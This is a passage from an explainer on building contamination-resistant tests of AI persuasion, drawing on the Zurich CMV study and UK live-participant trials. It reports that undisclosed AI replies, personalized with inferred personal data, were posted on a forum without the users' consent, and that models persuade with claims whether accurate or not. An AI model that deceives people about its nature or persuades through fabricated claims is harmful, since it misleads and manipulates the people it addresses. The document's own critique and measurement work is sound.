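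Researchers could run a direct experiment on CMV with an open model. They could take several thousand threads posted after the model's cutoff and randomly assign each to one of four groups. They would leave the first group out of the training data and add only the original posts from the second, the posts and replies from the third, and complete threads with deltas from the fourth. After the usual chatbot training, they would run a writing test and a judging test on all four groups. Random assignment would make topics and human baselines comparable across the groups. About 900 posts per group would be enough to detect a fall from 85% to 80%, and researchers could detect any gain that had spread to all four groups by comparing the results with those of an untouched copy of the model.

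Developers could use planted items to correct scores as well as to measure inflation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding some test items at known rates, so that the developer can learn how a memorized item looks in the model's predictions. One of their corrections replaces the result on each item with

c × q + (1 − c) × y

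where c is the estimated probability that the item is contaminated, q is the predicted chance of success without contamination, and y is the actual result. If a model wins on a post (y = 1) with c at 0.4 and q at 0.8, the post counts as 0.92 of a win.

Dropping the suspect items can make the corrected score too low, because the memorized threads may be on popular subjects that the model would handle well anyway, leaving only harder threads. The formula avoids this error if q is accurate, but c is hard to estimate for rarely copied text. In simulations with the Hubble models, simple membership tests identified items with 64 or more copies almost perfectly. For items with a single copy, their AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. The correction would therefore work best for famous threads and do little for a typical reply from 2014.

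## Which test designs avoid the problem, and at what cost?

Contaminated scores are hard to correct for ordinary threads, so it is better to build a test from material the model can't have trained on. Outsiders can't control what a model retains, so most designs use text written after the developer collected its data, or score the model on an outcome that no website records.

| Design | What it keeps from the model | What the model can still recall | Main cost |
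|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of an old corpus | Nothing, if the corpus was public before training | Arguments and outcomes | Almost none |
| Threads posted after the cutoff | The test's own replies and deltas | The same arguments from older threads | Regular rebuilding, and doubts about who wrote the human replies |
| Live participants | Any outcome | Arguments and facts on familiar subjects | Thousands of paid conversations |
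| Live forum posts | Any outcome | Arguments and facts on familiar subjects | Deceiving the forum's users |
| Newly written claims | Any earlier debate on the exact question | General arguments that fit many questions | Less realism, and human replies written to order |

### Held-out threads from an old corpus

Holding out part of a corpus guards against mistaking chance correlations for real ones. Someone who tests 200 features of a reply's wording on the same threads will find a few that predict deltas there only by chance, and testing those features on the held-out threads will reveal this.

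The Tan corpus's split into two parts doesn't guard against contamination, because a developer who copied r/ChangeMyView in 2020 would have copied both. Dönmez and Falenska merged the parts because they weren't training a model on either. They lost no protection, since the split couldn't remove anything the models had already learned.

A split is still useful when researchers give a model extra training on CMV, because it shows whether the model has only memorized the extra examples. They should keep all the replies to a post on the same side of the split, or the model could learn about a test post from replies in the training set. On some other tasks, organizers keep the answers to a held-out set secret and score the predictions that people submit. That isn't possible with existing CMV threads, because their deltas are already public.

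### Threads posted after the cutoff

Aerni and colleagues built a set of newer text from two other Reddit forums. To compare models with human writers, they took 1,000 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, where users write short stories, and 1,000 questions from r/explainlikeimfive. They used only text posted after the training cutoffs of all the models in the study. A researcher could do the same with CMV:

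1. Find the latest cutoff among all the models involved, including any model that acts as judge or listener, and add a margin of a few months.
2. Collect posts from after that date, and wait a few weeks for posters to award their deltas.
3. Search older threads for posts that make nearly the same case, and either drop the new ones or score them separately.
4. Save a copy and test all the models on it within a short period, with browsing off.
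5. Build a new set when a newer model's cutoff passes the dates of the old one.

CMV may not supply enough posts for this. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies to 1,061 CMV posts. In its summary of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team reports that only 478 observations remained after it discarded posts that had since been deleted, or about 120 usable posts a month. If 30% of those had a winning reply, as in the busier threads that Tan and colleagues studied, collecting 900 posts with a winning human reply would take about two years. By then, the oldest posts would probably predate the newest models' cutoffs. Using several comparisons per post or paying people to write the human replies would shorten the wait.

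Stated cutoffs are also vague. They usually describe a model's initial training, but later stages may use newer text, and companies sometimes update a model without renaming it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o on live participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although as far as the researchers knew, only the later training differed. A test report should therefore give a model's exact version as well as its name, though the difference between these two versions isn't evidence of contamination.

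Another weakness is that new threads often repeat old arguments, such as the usual objections to banning cars. The Zurich team probably made this more common by excluding posts that required knowledge from after December 2023, the earliest cutoff among its models. This reduces topic drift, but it favours subjects on which the models have already seen many arguments. Scoring posts about recent events separately from posts on perennial subjects would at least show how much this choice matters.

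Testing a model only on threads posted after its training cutoff doesn't work if the model can browse, since it can look up a new thread as easily as an old one. Turning browsing off solves this, but then the test doesn't measure how the model performs with its usual tools. Researchers can instead collect the model's answers before the outcome exists. In a writing test, they would give the model each post within minutes of its going up and save the reply without posting it. In a judging test, the model would predict which of the first few replies will receive a delta before the poster has awarded one. The model then can't have learned the outcome from training or browsing, whatever its true cutoff. But researchers have to monitor the forum continuously, and they can't rerun the test on a later model under the same conditions.

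Access to the data is also a problem. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used posts and comments from 51 forums up to December 2024, taken from archived Pushshift data. A company that wants fresh threads for commercial use would need a licence from Reddit, and might not be able to share the threads with outsiders checking its results. Publishing only the posts' addresses would help, but users will delete some of the posts.

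### Are the human replies still human?

People certainly wrote the replies in the Tan corpus, but nobody can be equally sure about a reply from 2026.

Measured shares of AI text on Reddit are low, though they depend heavily on the method. La Cava and colleagues scanned 9 million comments and 2.1 million posts from 2022 to 2024. In discussion forums, including CMV, they flagged at most 1.28% of comments in any month. The flagged share of CMV's original posts reached 3.45% in the third quarter of 2024. These figures are conservative because the researchers considered only texts of at least 250 tokens and flagged a text only when the detector's confidence was at least 99%. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled their overall estimate.

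The detector may also have missed a lot of AI-written text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the same detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognize only GPT-4o's writing in Reddit comments. Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector and put the AI share of Reddit text at about 2.5% by mid-2024. But that detector had flagged about 1.3% in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the true share may have been closer to 1%.

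The most recent figures come from Pangram, which sells AI detection. In April to June 2026, it classed 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Replies were 98% human-written, so most of the AI text was in standalone posts. The data came from users of Pangram's browser extension who had agreed to share it, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. These users aren't a random sample of readers, and the figures cover Reddit as a whole, not CMV alone.

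Even if only 2% of replies are AI-written, the share among winning replies could be much higher. If a is the AI share of all replies, and AI-written and human replies win deltas at rates p and h, the AI share of winning replies is

a·p / (a·p + (1 − a)·h)

In the Zurich experiment, AI replies based only on the post won deltas about 17% of the time, compared with 2.7% for human replies. At those rates, if AI wrote 2% of all replies, it would write 11% of the winning ones. The 11% is probably too high for replies that ordinary users post with AI, because the Zurich team chose each reply from 16 candidates. If AI replies won only as often as human ones, their share of winning replies would also be 2%.

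AI text in the baseline lowers a model's score. Suppose a model beats human replies 85% of the time and AI replies half the time. If 11% of the supposedly human replies in new threads are AI-written, its score on those threads is 0.89 × 85 + 0.11 × 50, or about 81. The model would appear to do four points worse on new threads than on old ones, even without training-data contamination.

Paying people to write replies to new posts under supervision would largely prevent this, although a determined writer could still retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

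### Live participants

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports a test of AI against expert human persuaders, with live participants as the audience. The researchers come from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered all four, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data.

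In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

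| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters were strong opponents who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI, read their old transcripts and saw what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

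The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75%. The limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

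Contamination in the strict sense can't explain these results, because the conversations took place after the models were trained. The models couldn't have copied a winning reply or remembered an outcome. But they had probably trained on many arguments about the ten issues, since the debaters picked stances they expected to argue well. Many of the AI's 37 claims per conversation must have come from its training data, though it got some of them wrong. The design therefore rules out recall of the test itself but not recall of arguments, and recalled arguments are a problem only for a claim that the model invented them.

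Tests with live participants can also measure outcomes that a grade for a forum reply can't. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

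The main cost is money. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour and its typical conversation lengths, paying participants for their conversation time alone would cost roughly £50,000. The persuaders cost extra, including £140 an hour for the canvassers. Comparing models with existing human material is cheaper. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found the models more persuasive. However, an advertisement is a weaker comparison than a human debater because it can't respond to what a participant says.

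Transcripts from live tests can also become training data. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. Withholding them also keeps them out of future training sets, but outsiders can't check which arguments the models reused in most of the conversations.

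### Live forum posts

People in a paid study know researchers are observing them, and may not care much about the issue. The Zurich experiment avoided both problems by trying to persuade CMV users who had posted their own views and didn't know they were in a study.

The team randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used GPT-4o fine-tuned on CMV comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and a semi-automated account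 posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The models couldn't have remembered these deltas, because nobody had awarded them yet. But the comparison with human users favors the AI replies, which were the best of 16, while the human baseline included every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones. The team also dropped more than half of the posts because of deletions, which would bias the result if persuaded posters were more or less likely than others to delete. A better comparison is with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the generic replies did better than 98% of them.

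The community-aligned result comes closest to a contamination experiment here, since the team deliberately trained a model on winning replies. That model did about half as well as the generic ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the generic condition also used two other companies' models and the extra training may have made the writing worse. But Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in their earlier work on the levers of persuasion. Training Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from a previous experiment didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points when a second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would be most persuasive. Training on successful arguments therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more persuasive, though both experiments tested models on new conversations,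 not the ones used in training.

No later test should copy the Zurich design. The university's ethics committee had approved the study and researchers had screened the comments for harmful content, but the posters hadn't consented, and the team used their histories to infer sensitive facts about them. CMV bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, and Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it afterwards. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, objected that the replies were unrequested and undisclosed.

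The experiment also damaged CMV as a source of human text. If the three conditions were about the same size, the team's accounts won roughly 70 deltas on the posts it analysed. Anyone collecting winning human replies from those four months has to exclude these accounts. Researchers can hide whether a persuader is human or AI and still have consent, as in the UK study, whose participants had agreed to take part in research. A private forum could use the same approach with volunteers who post their real views, which could recover some of CMV's realism.

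### New and private claims

All the designs so far can include subjects that people have argued about for years. To limit recalled arguments as well, a researcher can write new claims about an invented policy, such as a fictional town's plan to charge residents for rubbish by weight, or about a real but obscure local issue, such as whether a village should turn its disused school into a bus depot. The training data is unlikely to include a debate on either question, let alone a record of which argument won.

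General arguments would still apply. Charging by weight could be hard on large families and encourage roadside dumping, and a model's training data probably includes both points in discussions of real schemes. As with rewritten CMV posts, the researcher can add details that make such arguments less useful, such as that large families are exempt and the town has had no illegal dumping since a trial began.

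Invented claims are less realistic because nobody holds a long-standing view on them. In the UK study, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If that pattern extends to invented policies, which participants know nothing about, the test could overstate how well a model would do on a subject like immigration. Local issues are more realistic if the participants live nearby, but then the researcher has to find enough residents.

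Another difficulty is that a model can't cite real evidence about a fictional town, and participants can't check any evidence it makes up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a test could reward fabrication. The comparison would be fairer if the model and the human writers were given the same fact sheet and penalized for contradicting it. But this would remove much of the advantage that models get from supplying large amounts of information, so the test could understate the risk from a model in ordinary use.

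Testing a commercial model on private claims requires sending them to its developer, which may keep them unless a contract forbids it. The safest policy is to use each set of claims for one round of tests and then publish it, so that outsiders can inspect the claims once it no longer matters whether models train on them. Human replies needn't be expensive. At £12 an hour, 900 replies that take 20 minutes each would cost £3,600, though skilled writers would charge more and the graders' pay would be extra.

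For a routine writing test, the best compromise is probably to combine new CMV posts with commissioned human replies and a smaller set of invented claims. If a model does well on the posts but much worse on the invented claims, it may be relying on familiar arguments. Live conversations are worth their higher cost when the result could affect whether a company releases a model.

### What a test report should include

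Readers can't judge the risk of contamination without some basic facts about the test. A report on any persuasion test that uses forum text should give:

- **Thread dates.** The dates of the earliest and latest posts and replies, and the date on which the researchers collected them.
- **Cutoffs.** The exact version and stated training cutoff of every model, including judges and simulated listeners, and the dates of testing. Developers should also say whether any later training used forum text or votes.
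- **Overlap checks.** Which corpora the researchers searched, what counted as a match, and how many threads matched. If they asked the model to complete replies, they should give the number of attempts even when nothing turned up. Scores with and without the matching threads would be more useful still.
- **Browsing status.** Whether the model could search the web, which sites the researchers blocked, and whether it opened any of the test's own threads.
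- **Source of the baseline.** Who wrote the human replies and when, how the researchers selected them, what the writers earned, and what prevented them from using a chatbot.
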